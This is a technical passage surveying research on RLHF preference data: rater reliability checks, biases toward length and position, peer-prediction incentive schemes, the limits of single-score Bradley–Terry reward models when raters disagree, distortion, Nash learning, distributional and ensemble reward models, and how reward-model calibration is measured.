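*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) reports inconsistent scores in existing datasets. One PRISM rater gave the same exchange, a "Hello" and a standard greeting in reply, scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, the same person's scores for two prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 17% of comparisons. These are ratings of single items, so they don't directly show how often people would reverse a choice between two responses.

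A mismatch between a rater's answers to a repeated comparison can mean that the rater was careless, had no real preference or found the choice close. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who chooses one response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a reward model can reasonably learn. Repeats can't reveal a mistake that a rater makes every time. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will be consistent, as will someone who always picks the longer response. A rater who always picks the response on the left will also look consistent, unless the researchers swap the order of the responses.

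Removing inconsistent raters can change the results as well as reduce noise. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

### Expert checks and gold questions

An expert check compares a rater's choices with those of someone the developer trusts. It can reveal that a rater has misunderstood the instructions, but experts may also disagree with each other. In the 2020 summarisation study, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time on one set of pairs, while labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. When researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion may have corrected errors or led people to defer to one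 another, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate.

The same study found that dropping labelers who agreed less with the researchers did not improve the reward model. To detect gradual changes in labelers' standards, it also tracked how often they preferred a reference summary to one from a fixed model. That rate stayed roughly constant.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that checking raters against experts is inefficient for preference data because careful people can legitimately differ. In the paper's model, a rater judges some pairs carefully and chooses at random on the rest. Suppose η, the probability that a careful rater picks the more popular response, is 0.8. A fully careful rater then agrees with an equally careful expert on 68% of pairs, and a rater who guesses half the time agrees on 59%. Telling these two raters apart with a 5% error rate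 takes about 300 checked pairs.

Liu and colleagues therefore propose checking raters against their own earlier answers. If careful raters always repeated their choices, a rater who guessed on half the comparisons would do so only 62.5% of the time, and ten repeats would usually be enough to detect the guessing. Real raters are less consistent, so more repeats would be needed.

Gold questions are pairs whose answer the developer considers certain, mixed in with ordinary work. A rater who guesses half the time gets 75% of them right and has a 6% chance of answering ten in a row correctly. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the labelling company Scale used gold questions to continually estimate each worker's reliability. According to the paper, the gold questions became easier to distinguish from the real work as the model's outputs changed during training.

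Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that gold questions should have highly certain answers and look like ordinary questions. In their experiments, such questions revealed raters' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which tell people to give a particular answer.

Because gold questions are easy, they can't show how well a rater judges close pairs. They also miss biases that happen to give the right answer. If the better response is always longer, a rater who looks only at length gets a perfect score. *Users as Annotators* (2025) avoids the need for known answers by showing users responses from two models, one known to be better overall, and treating a preference for the better model as a sign of reliability. This method needs many comparisons per user because the weaker model sometimes gives the better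 response. It also penalises users who sincerely prefer the weaker model's style.

### Length, style and confident tone

High agreement doesn't rule out bias, because raters may share it. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of pairs on which raters disagreed and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Length or level of detail played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and formatting in 20% and 32%. Errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24%. Earlier research had found that raters favour long responses on average, but these results suggest that individuals also differ in how much detail they want. (The next section considers how far such disagreement reflects differences in values.)

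Raters seldom mention style when they explain their choices. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify raters' written reasons and found that only 5.9% mentioned stylistic factors and 1.4% mentioned factors related to sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement with the user. Earlier studies had found that both substantially influence judgements. The paper attributes the difference to its instructions to focus on substance, but raters may also have failed to notice or report the influence of style.

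Evidence about confident tone is also indirect. Bai and colleagues didn't expect crowdworkers to check facts, and the workers often preferred responses with broken web links. On a separate test of honesty and helpfulness, the reward model trained on their choices made three high-confidence mistakes, each time scoring a thorough, sophisticated-sounding answer with misleading information above one that admitted ignorance. Researchers wrote at least the worst of these examples by hand, and it probably differed from the training data, so raters' preference for confidence may not fully explain the mistakes.

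Position bias is easier to measure because developers can randomise the order of the responses. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters answered on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was −0.003, so there was no detectable overall preference for either position, although individual raters could have opposite biases that cancel out. The average for code was −0.128, a small but statistically significant lean towards the first response. Wang and colleagues note that uneven placement of the models could also cause this.

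None of these figures measures how much a longer or more confident response would change a given person's choice. Measuring this would take an experiment with pairs of responses that differ only in length or tone.

### Paying for truthful comparisons

A company can pay raters bonuses for good results on repeats or gold questions. Liu and colleagues, in the paper on self-consistency checks, compare such contracts with an ideal one in which the company can observe quality directly. With n checked answers, the company's loss relative to this ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n if pay rises steadily with the score, but only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) if there is a single bonus for passing a threshold.

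Peer prediction uses other raters' answers in place of checks. Paying people whenever they agree would not work, because everyone could earn the full amount by always choosing the first response. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, solve this with a bonus for one kind of agreement and a penalty for another. One rater compares response A with B, a second compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. Record each answer as s = 1 if the rater prefers the first-named response and −1 otherwise. The first rater's payment is

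s₁s₂ − s₁s₃.

If the first rater prefers A to B, A is probably good and B is probably bad. C is then more likely to beat B than to beat A, so the first rater should expect to agree with the second rater more often than with the third.

Suppose all six orders of the three responses are equally likely and everyone perceives the true order. When A is better than B, C beats B two thirds of the time and beats A one third of the time. A truthful answer therefore earns 2/3 on average, a false one −2/3 and a random one 0. If each rater perceives each pair correctly only 80% of the time, a truthful answer earns 0.24. When everyone always chooses the first-named response, the two terms cancel and everyone earns nothing. (Adding 2 to every payment would ensure that nobody owes money.)

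Chen and colleagues prove that if everyone else is truthful, a rater earns strictly more on average by telling the truth than by using any other strategy. If all raters use the same strategy, none pays more than telling the truth, although reversing every answer pays the same. The proof assumes strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if most people prefer A to B and B to C, an even larger majority prefers A to C. It also assumes that raters have similar tastes, share the same expectations about the responses and care only about their average pay. Chen and colleagues warn that the scheme can fail when opinions are polarised, because a rater with unusual tastes may earn more by lying.

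The scheme needs comparisons that link at least three responses. Many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, so developers would have to collect more.

Chen and colleagues tested the payments on existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people with similar backgrounds. More than 75% of them would have earned a positive amount with their real answers, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. But nobody was trying to earn the payments, so the test doesn't show how people would behave under the scheme.

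The theorem also considers only strategies based on what a rater thinks of the pair. If all raters instead agree to choose the longer response, they earn 2/3 on average, because length orders responses consistently and without noise. This is almost three times what they would earn from honest judgement with 80% accuracy, so a payment scheme could encourage raters to rely on length.

Other research relaxes some of these assumptions. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, calls shared expectations the biggest barrier to practical use and proves that a large and diverse pool of participants can replace them. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) addresses raters who don't simply maximise average pay, for instance because they receive a bonus only above a certain score. Its scheme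 for two-way choices makes truthful raters at least as likely as others to reach any given score. It is less certain whether people respond to such incentives. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) cites laboratory experiments in which participants did not always tell the truth under peer prediction, and suggests this may be partly because several strategies are stable.

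## What does a single score represent when raters disagree?

Careful, consistent raters can still disagree because they want different things. On a single pair this causes no difficulty, since a strictly proper loss settles at the gap that corresponds to η, whatever the reason for the disagreement. But a reward model gives each response one score, and that score has to serve in every pair the response could belong to. The loss recovers η only if some set of scores in the model class reproduces the preference probabilities of all pairs at once. (An earlier section covered the guarantees that hold when such scores exist.)

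### A population that no set of scores fits

Suppose 55% of raters rank A over B over C, the other 45% rank B over C over A, and everyone always chooses according to their ranking. Then 55% prefer A to B and to C, and everyone prefers B to C. Voting theorists call A a Condorcet winner because a majority prefers it to each of the other options.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A over C are the sum of the log-odds of A over B and of B over C. Here those are 0.20 and infinity, so practically everyone would have to prefer A to C, but only 55% do. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at scores of 1.52 for B, 0.99 for A and 0 for C.

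| Pair | Share of raters who prefer the first | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| B and C | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| A and C | 0.55 | 0.73 |

The fitted model ranks B over A over C, an order that nobody in the population holds, and predicts that only 37% of raters prefer A to B. More labels would not fix this. The model's average log loss is 0.571, while a model that could set the score difference for each pair independently would reach 0.459. Mohri and Zhong call this difference of 0.112 the minimisability gap.

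The problem arises even when individual raters are not perfectly decisive. Suppose every rater follows a personal Bradley–Terry model. For half of them, A's score is 3 higher than B's, and B and C have equal scores. For the other half, A and B have equal scores, and both are 3 higher than C's. Overall, 73% of choices favour A over B, 73% favour B over C and 95% favour A over C. A single set of Bradley–Terry scores that matched the first two figures would predict 88% for the third.

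### Why the scores follow average win rates

Let wᵢⱼ be the share of all labels that come from the pair of responses i and j. If the score sᵢ rises slightly, the average Bradley–Terry loss changes at the rate

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) − ηᵢⱼ).

At the minimum, this rate is zero for every response, so each response's predicted wins equal its observed wins. In the example, the model mispredicts all three pairs but still matches these totals. It predicts 0.37 + 0.73 = 1.10 wins for A over its two comparisons, and raters give A 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10. For B, both totals are 1.45.

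When every pair has the same number of labels, this condition also determines the order of the scores. If response i has a higher fitted score than response j, the model gives i a higher probability than j of beating any third response, and a probability above one half of beating j. Response i therefore has more predicted wins than j and, by the condition, more observed wins. The scores thus rank responses by average win rate, which is 72.5% for B, 55% for A and 22.5% for C.

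Voting theorists call this ranking the Borda count. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove the equivalence for unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and scores that can take any value, with or without a penalty on large scores. B would still rank first if IPO's squared loss replaced the logistic loss, because the scores that minimise the squared loss are themselves average win rates.

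Putting B first is defensible because B is everyone's first or second choice, whereas A is the last choice of 45% of raters. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) says the Borda count favours consensus candidates and smooths over sharp disagreement, but can pass over a Condorcet winner. The prediction of 0.37 is harder to defend because it is wrong about what raters prefer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also manipulate a Borda count. If the 55% group falsely ranked A first, C second and B last, their favourite, A, would come first with an average win rate of 55%, ahead of C at 50% and B at 45%.

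### The choice of pairs

The balance between predicted and observed wins depends on the weights wᵢⱼ, so the fitted scores depend on which pairs the developer asks raters to compare. The table shows the same population under three labelling schemes.

| Share of labels on A–B, B–C and A–C | Predicted share preferring A to B | Top response |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.52 | A |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.37 | B |
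| 10%, 45%, 45% | 0.15 | B |

A ranks first only if more than about 69% of the labels compare A with B. When few labels compare the two, their order depends mostly on how each does against C. B always beats C, so its score rises far above A's.

Near-copies of a response have a similar effect. If a language model often writes answers like C, random pairs will often include one, and B's score will rise from beating them. A reward model's score for a response therefore partly reflects which responses it was compared with. This dependence disappears when the Bradley–Terry model holds for the whole population, because one set of scores is then right for every pair.

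### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity, the instructions the rater received, the day of the week, and random errors of judgement. In their formal model, a response a has utility u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, and the rater picks the response with the higher utility. Because the reward model doesn't receive z, it can fit only the average of these choices over z.

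They illustrate the consequences with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 0.05 units of utility when an answer mentions the grant and 20% gain 0.8, mentioning it raises average utility by 0.12. But the answer that mentions the grant wins only 20% of comparisons, so training would steer the chatbot away from mentioning it.

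This happens because a comparison records which response a person prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count averages each person's percentile for a response, which is the share of all responses that the person values less. Averaging utilities instead gives more weight to people with strong feelings. That can help, as in the Pell Grant case, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

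The Borda count ranks responses by average utility if, for example, people's deviations from the average are independent and identically distributed across responses, and small differences between two deviations can occur. These assumptions fit random errors of judgement better than real conflicts of interest, in which some responses divide people and others don't. Without such a condition, the Borda ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility even if the majority prefers the response with higher average utility in every pair.

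No other method of analysing the comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility. In the population of 55% and 45%, suppose the larger group values A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the smaller group values them at 0, 1 and 0.5. Average utility is then 0.55 for A and about 0.95 for B. If the larger group instead values them at 1, 0.1 and 0, and the smaller at 0, 0.2 and 0.1, the averages are 0.55 for A and about 0.15 for B. Both populations make the same choices. Least-squares regression on ratings of single responses would distinguish them because it estimates average utility, but only if everyone used the rating scale in the same way.

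### Distortion

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much average utility a developer can lose by relying on comparisons. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio, across populations, of the best average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the trained policy. A distortion of 2 means that users could get half the average utility that the best policy would have given them.

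Their model assumes that each user has a personal utility between 0 and 1 for every response, which is a weaker assumption than a shared utility. A user chooses the first response of a pair with probability σ(b(u₁ − u₂)), where the constant b, the same for all users, sets how reliably people pick what they prefer. Users who barely prefer one response to the other choose almost at random, so the pooled labels contain some information about the strength of preferences. The analysis covers one prompt at a time, and its main results assume unlimited labels.

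The trace is imperfect because σ is curved. Its slope at zero is ¼, but its average slope between 0 and b is only (σ(b) − ½)/b. Small differences in utility therefore move the vote more, per unit of utility, than large ones. The ratio of the two slopes is

D = (b/2) × (1 + exp(−b)) / (1 − exp(−b)).

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below D when there are many responses. In their construction, a minority cares greatly about one special response. Suppose b = 4.6, at which users choose the worst response over the best 1% of the time. Suppose also that 19% of users value the special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81% value it at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Every pair then splits almost evenly, because the minority's strong preference for the special response cancels the majority's weak preference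 against it. The special response therefore can't be identified from the labels, although its average utility is about 0.19 and that of every other response is about 0.08. As the majority's preference becomes weaker, the ratio of these averages approaches D, which is 2.34 at this b.

| Method | Distortion if the policy can move freely | Distortion if it must stay near a reference model |
|---|---|---|
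| Any method, one comparison per user | at least D | at least D |
| Nash learning (described below) | D | D |
| RLHF and DPO | at most D², and at least about b when b is large | can grow exponentially with b |

At b = 4.6, D² is about 5.5. The exponential result in the last cell depends on a mismatch in which most comparisons involve a response c that the reference model almost never writes. The reward model then learns mainly how often other responses beat c. A response b₁ that a tiny minority loves can beat c slightly more often than a response a₁ that the majority mildly likes. The trained policy can't move far enough from the reference model to produce c often, and it picks b₁ over a₁, although a₁ has a far higher average utility. If the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded for any b.

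Many developers compare responses that their own model wrote, which reduces this mismatch. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses come from the reference model. They also apply their results to Chatbot Arena, which fits a Bradley–Terry model to votes on chatbots and shows new and highly ranked ones more often. The top rankings on such a leaderboard may depend on how often each chatbot is shown as well as on how useful the chatbots are.

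### Cycles and models that compare pairs directly

Majorities can also form cycles. If a third of raters rank A over B over C, a third rank B over C over A, and a third rank C over A over B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A reward model fit with the Bradley–Terry loss gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

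Cycles can arise between policies even when people agree completely about individual responses. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example in which responses are numbers and everyone prefers the higher one. One policy picks at random from 2, 4 and 9, another from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. Such examples show that cycles are possible but not how common they are among real responses.

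*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that most theoretical work converts score differences into probabilities with a link function, which rules out cycles. A general preference model avoids this restriction by taking both responses as input and predicting η directly. The only structural requirement is that the probabilities for the two orders add up to 1. A sufficiently flexible model trained with a strictly proper loss and enough data would predict 0.55, 1.00 and 0.55 in the first example, and two thirds for each pair in the cycle.

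This flexibility also lets the model predict preferences that no population of consistent raters could produce, such as 90% preferring A to B, 90% B to C and 90% C to A. A consistent rater can agree with at most two of these three preferences, so the shares can't add up to more than 200%, but here they add up to 270%. Because the model doesn't score responses, a developer also needs a rule for choosing among them.

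### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning supplies such a rule by treating the choice of policy as a game. Two policies each write a response, and the preference model gives the probability that people prefer the first policy's response. The goal is a policy that wins at least half the time against every opponent. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) writes it as the solution of

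max over π, min over π′, of P(π beats π′),

which is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can gain by changing strategy. Practical versions penalise both players for moving away from a reference model. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies the idea to diffusion models, subtracts a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence for the first player and adds it for the second.

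In the population of 55% and 45%, the unpenalised solution always produces A, since A beats both alternatives. When the preferences form a cycle, the solution is a mixture of responses. If A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 80%, the solution produces A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time. No fixed response beats this mixture more than half the time.

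The distortion bound follows from this property. Since the Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against the policy with the highest average utility, and since straight lines bound the curve σ from above and below, Gölz and colleagues obtain

0 ≤ b × (¼ × average utility of the Nash policy − ℓ × best average utility),

where ℓ = (σ(b) − ½)/b. Rearranging gives a distortion of at most ¼/ℓ, which is D. The argument never uses the frequencies with which raters saw each pair, so an odd choice of pairs can't undermine it as long as every pair receives enough labels.

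Nash learning has a better worst case, but it can still do worse for some populations. In the utility example where the averages are 0.55 for A and 0.95 for B, Nash learning chooses A, while the Bradley–Terry scores rank B first. Choosing A gives 45% of users their least preferred response. Neither method has a finite guarantee in this example, because users always pick what they prefer, which corresponds to an infinite b.

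*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) addresses the last problem by letting the policy depend on known facts about the user. Its algorithm, GLHF, learns from one comparison per user and achieves the bound D for every group in a chosen list at the same time, even if the groups overlap. If the members of a group share a favourite response that the policy can choose, the group's distortion approaches 1.

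Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They treated the ratings as utilities and simulated one noise-free comparison per person. They measured distortion in six overlapping groups, such as those defined by age or coffee expertise. In the worst-off group, distortion averaged 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning, 1.12 for serving a coffee at random and 1.08 for GLHF. Compared with serving a coffee at random, ordinary Nash learning and a version of GLHF without groups both raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups. The researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the data, which may favour methods that use groups. Still, typical losses may be far below the worst case, since even 1.28 is small compared with the theoretical guarantee for noise-free choices, which is infinite.

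### A distribution of scores for each response

Distributional preference learning, the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, keeps scores but gives each response a range of them. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response. If raters prefer the first response, the loss is

−log Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The other version predicts probabilities for a fixed list of possible scores. In both, the spread represents disagreement or other hidden context, and it doesn't vanish with more data.

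The version with a list of scores can fit the running example exactly. B always scores 2 and C always scores 1, while A scores 3 with probability 0.55 and 0 with probability 0.45. Independent draws from these distributions reproduce all three preference probabilities. The spread in A's scores also identifies it as the divisive response, which a single score could not do.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's preference data, in which half the labels reflect helpfulness and half harmlessness. A model trained on both halves gets no information about which criterion a rater used. The researchers measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots, and how often it agreed with raters about helpfulness.

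| Model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

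The cautious versions rank responses by the first percentile of the predicted distribution instead of the mean. They did better than the single score on harmful prompts, while the distributional models that used the mean did worse, so the benefit came from avoiding responses with a wide spread. The models also detected the mixed criteria without being given any information about them. The response itself explained 89% of the variation in utility for helpfulness labels and 77% for harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the combination.

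Caution is appropriate here because the divisive answers were harmful. It is a poor policy when raters disagree about taste or need, because it could suppress responses that some users dislike but others value highly.

### Ensembles of reward models

A policy trained with accurate preference probabilities may still not reflect the range of opinion. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that with two possible responses, RLHF's optimal policy produces each in proportion to π_ref × p^(1/β), where π_ref is the reference model's probability of producing it, p is the share of people who prefer it, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If the reference model produces both equally often, 55% of people prefer the first, and β is 0.1, the policy produces the first 88% of the time. At β = 0.01, it almost never produces the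 second.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, therefore train several reward models, each with its own policy. An ensemble consists of reward functions r₁ to r_k with weights α₁ to α_k that add up to 1. For any pair of responses, p̂ is the total weight of the functions that score the first response higher. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average of (p̂ − η)² over pairs is at most ε.

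Perfect pairwise calibration is stricter than calibration in the usual sense because it requires the right probability on every pair. A model that always predicts 0.5 fails unless raters are evenly split on every pair. In the running example, two weighted reward functions together achieve perfect pairwise calibration. One ranks A over B over C and has weight 0.55, and the other ranks B over C over A and has weight 0.45.

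Small ensembles are enough for approximate calibration. Assume that each rater has a consistent ranking that some reward function can express. Draw k raters at random and give each one's reward function a weight of 1/k. On a pair with preference probability η, p̂ is the average of k independent votes, so its expected squared error is

η(1 − η)/k ≤ 1/(4k).

The same limit holds for the average over all pairs. At least one ensemble must do no worse than average, so some ensemble of ⌈1/(4ε)⌉ reward functions is ε-pairwise calibrated. For a typical error of 10 percentage points (ε = 0.01), 25 reward functions are enough, however many raters or responses there are. The proof doesn't provide a way to find them, because no developer observes a rater's complete reward function.

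Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for one prompt with a finite list of m responses and every η known exactly. If such an ensemble exists, it needs at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 reward functions, but it is hard to decide whether any mixture of rankings could produce the given probabilities. Halpern and colleagues prove that an efficient test for this would also give an efficient way to find the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons, which is an NP-hard problem. Their result doesn't rule out efficient methods for approximate calibration.

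A calibrated ensemble could still contain reward functions that most people would find objectionable. Halpern and colleagues show how to remove such outliers with a limited loss of calibration, but the guarantee is loose when raters often disagree. Suppose the best single reward function contradicts 25% of judgements, and the developer defines an outlier as a function that contradicts more than three times as many, or over 75%. The theorem still allows outliers to have up to half the total weight.

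### Training an ensemble and testing it

The training procedure adds one reward model at a time. The first is trained to minimise the squared error between σ(Δ) and the share of raters who chose each response. Each later model is trained, also with squared error, on the residual, the observed share minus the current ensemble's p̂. After each addition, the procedure recomputes all the weights to minimise the ensemble's error on the training pairs. This is a heuristic with no guarantee of finding the best ensemble. For example, a new model can't match a negative residual, because σ(Δ) is always positive.

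Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of eight models, all based on Llama 3 8B, on four datasets.

| Dataset | Pairs | Judgements per pair | Average share choosing the majority response |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit summaries | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

PersonalLLM's judgements come from ten reward models, not people. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four models had a lower squared error than any single reward function whose whole vote goes to one response. The improvement tapered off at around six models. The models in an ensemble also ranked sets of 100 responses differently, though those trained on the small Reddit dataset were the most alike.

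The comparison favours the ensemble because it treats a single reward model as if it could predict only 0 or 1, rather than a probability σ(Δ). In the running example, the best ranking with only 0-or-1 predictions has an average squared error of 0.135. The Bradley–Terry model has an error of 0.032, even though it puts the wrong response first, and the ensemble of two has zero error. A single reward model that predicts σ(Δ) would have been a more informative baseline.

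The errors on real data also include noise from the small number of raters. If η is 0.75 and four people judge the pair, the observed share differs from η by chance, which adds about 0.047 to the squared error of even a perfect ensemble. Halpern and colleagues prove that this amount doesn't depend on the ensemble, so it doesn't affect which ensemble is best.

With the resulting policies, a developer can, for instance, show users a range of answers, pick the policy that suits a user's stated preferences, or sample a policy according to the weights. In the running example, sampling would produce A 55% of the time and B 45%.

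But the members of an ensemble needn't correspond to real groups of people. Suppose raters split evenly on all three pairs of A, B and C. Half might rank A over B over C and half the reverse, making B nobody's favourite. Or all six rankings might be equally common, making B the favourite of a third of raters. Pairwise labels without rater identities can't distinguish these cases, so Halpern and colleagues aim for any ensemble that matches the pairwise preferences, and suggest collecting rankings of larger sets to learn more.

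### The case for keeping one score

A single score takes less computation to use. To choose the best of 16 responses, a reward model evaluates each one once, while a pairwise model might have to evaluate all 120 pairs. Training time for the ensembles grows in proportion to the number of models, and each model also needs its own policy. Standard reinforcement learning maximises a number, whereas a Nash equilibrium is harder to compute because the best policy changes whenever the opponent's does.

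Assuming transitivity can be useful even when the data violate it. Some apparent cycles come from careless choices or small samples, and a single score averages them out instead of fitting them. A single score also lets the model predict preferences for pairs that nobody has compared, which it must do with typical preference data. A general preference model has fewer constraints, so it may need more data to reach the same accuracy on new pairs.

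If a developer must give everyone the same response, a more detailed model of preferences doesn't remove the need to compromise. Someone still has to choose between the Condorcet winner that 45% of users like least and the alternative that everyone finds acceptable. The case for more detailed models is stronger when the developer can serve different responses to different users, or wants to know which responses divide them.

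Developers can check how much worse a single score predicts choices by training a pairwise preference model on the same labels and comparing the two models' log losses on new pairs. In the running example, the losses would be 0.459 for an ideal pairwise model and 0.571 for the single score. A small difference would suggest that one score is adequate for predicting choices. It wouldn't show that raters agree, because an evenly divided population can fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, with equal scores for every response.

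## How is calibration measured, and how well calibrated are reward models?

Calibration is how closely a reward model's predicted probabilities match raters' choices. To measure it, researchers group pairs with similar predictions and compare the average prediction in each group with how often raters chose the first response. The model's log loss on new pairs depends both on calibration and on how well the model separates clear pairs from close ones.

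### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 pairs, with the responses in random order and one label per pair. To keep the example simple, each of the model's predictions takes one of only four values.

| Predicted probability | Pairs | Raters chose the first | Observed frequency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
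| 0.4 | 300 | 135 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 165 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency in each group against the predicted probability. The points of a perfectly calibrated model all lie on the diagonal. Here every observed frequency is closer to one half than the predicted probability is, so the model is overconfident.

The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the differences, weighting each group by its size:

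ECE = 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.07.

So the predictions are off by seven percentage points on average. Real models rarely make exactly the same prediction twice, so researchers divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, often ten, and use the average prediction in each bin.

### Calibration and sharpness in the Brier score

A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. A model that answers 0.5 for every randomly ordered pair is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which response is better. The Brier score reveals this problem because it also depends on how well the model separates pairs where the first response is preferred from pairs where the second is.

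Take a group of pairs with prediction p and observed frequency o. A fraction o of the labels cost (1 − p)² and the rest cost p², so the average cost is

o(1 − p)² + (1 − o)p² = (p − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first term is the squared calibration error. The second is the disagreement that remains within the group. If the first response wins half of all comparisons, o(1 − o) equals ¼ − (o − ½)², and averaging over groups gives

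Brier score = ¼ + average of (p − o)² − average of (o − ½)².

The last average measures sharpness, here meaning how far the model's groups separate pairs with different outcomes. (Statisticians often call it resolution and use "sharpness" for the spread of the predictions themselves.)

| Model | ECE | Calibration term | Sharpness term | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 0.07 | 0.0055 | 0.0375 | 0.2180 | 65% |
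| The example with corrected probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0.0375 | 0.2125 | 65% |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2500 | 50% |

Correcting the probabilities improves the Brier score only slightly, because most of the score comes from disagreement among raters. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses the Brier score and log loss as its main measures and the ECE as a secondary one, so that a constant prediction can't look strong just by matching the average outcome.

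### Pitfalls in measuring calibration

Preference datasets usually list the chosen response first. If a developer computes σ(Δ) in that order, the first response wins every comparison, and the ECE is one minus the average prediction. The example model's ECE would be 0.40, and the version with corrected probabilities would have an ECE of 0.43, so correcting the probabilities would appear to make calibration worse. *RewardUQ*, a 2026 comparison of methods for estimating reward models' uncertainty, avoids this problem by evaluating each pair in both orders, with opposite labels. A developer can also avoid it by comparing the model's confidence in the higher-scored response with how often raters chose that response.

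Small samples inflate the ECE because it counts chance deviations in either direction as errors. If a model correctly predicts 0.5 for every pair in a bin, the observed frequency still differs from 0.5 by an average of about 0.12 when the bin holds 10 pairs, 0.04 when it holds 100 and 0.013 when it holds 1,000. With 100 test pairs spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model whose predictions are near 0.5 would have an ECE of about 0.12.

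Using fewer bins reduces this noise but can hide real errors. Suppose a model gives its favored response a 0.6 chance of being preferred on half the pairs, where raters choose it 70% of the time, and a 0.9 chance on the other half, where they choose it 80% of the time. Each prediction is off by 0.1, but in a single bin from 0.5 to 1 the average prediction and the observed frequency are both 0.75, so the ECE is zero. Equal-width bins also work poorly when predictions cluster. *RewardUQ* reports that small reward models' predictions bunch around 0.5, which leaves few pairs in the outer bins. Bins with equal numbers of pairs avoid this, but they group very different predictions together where pairs are scarce.

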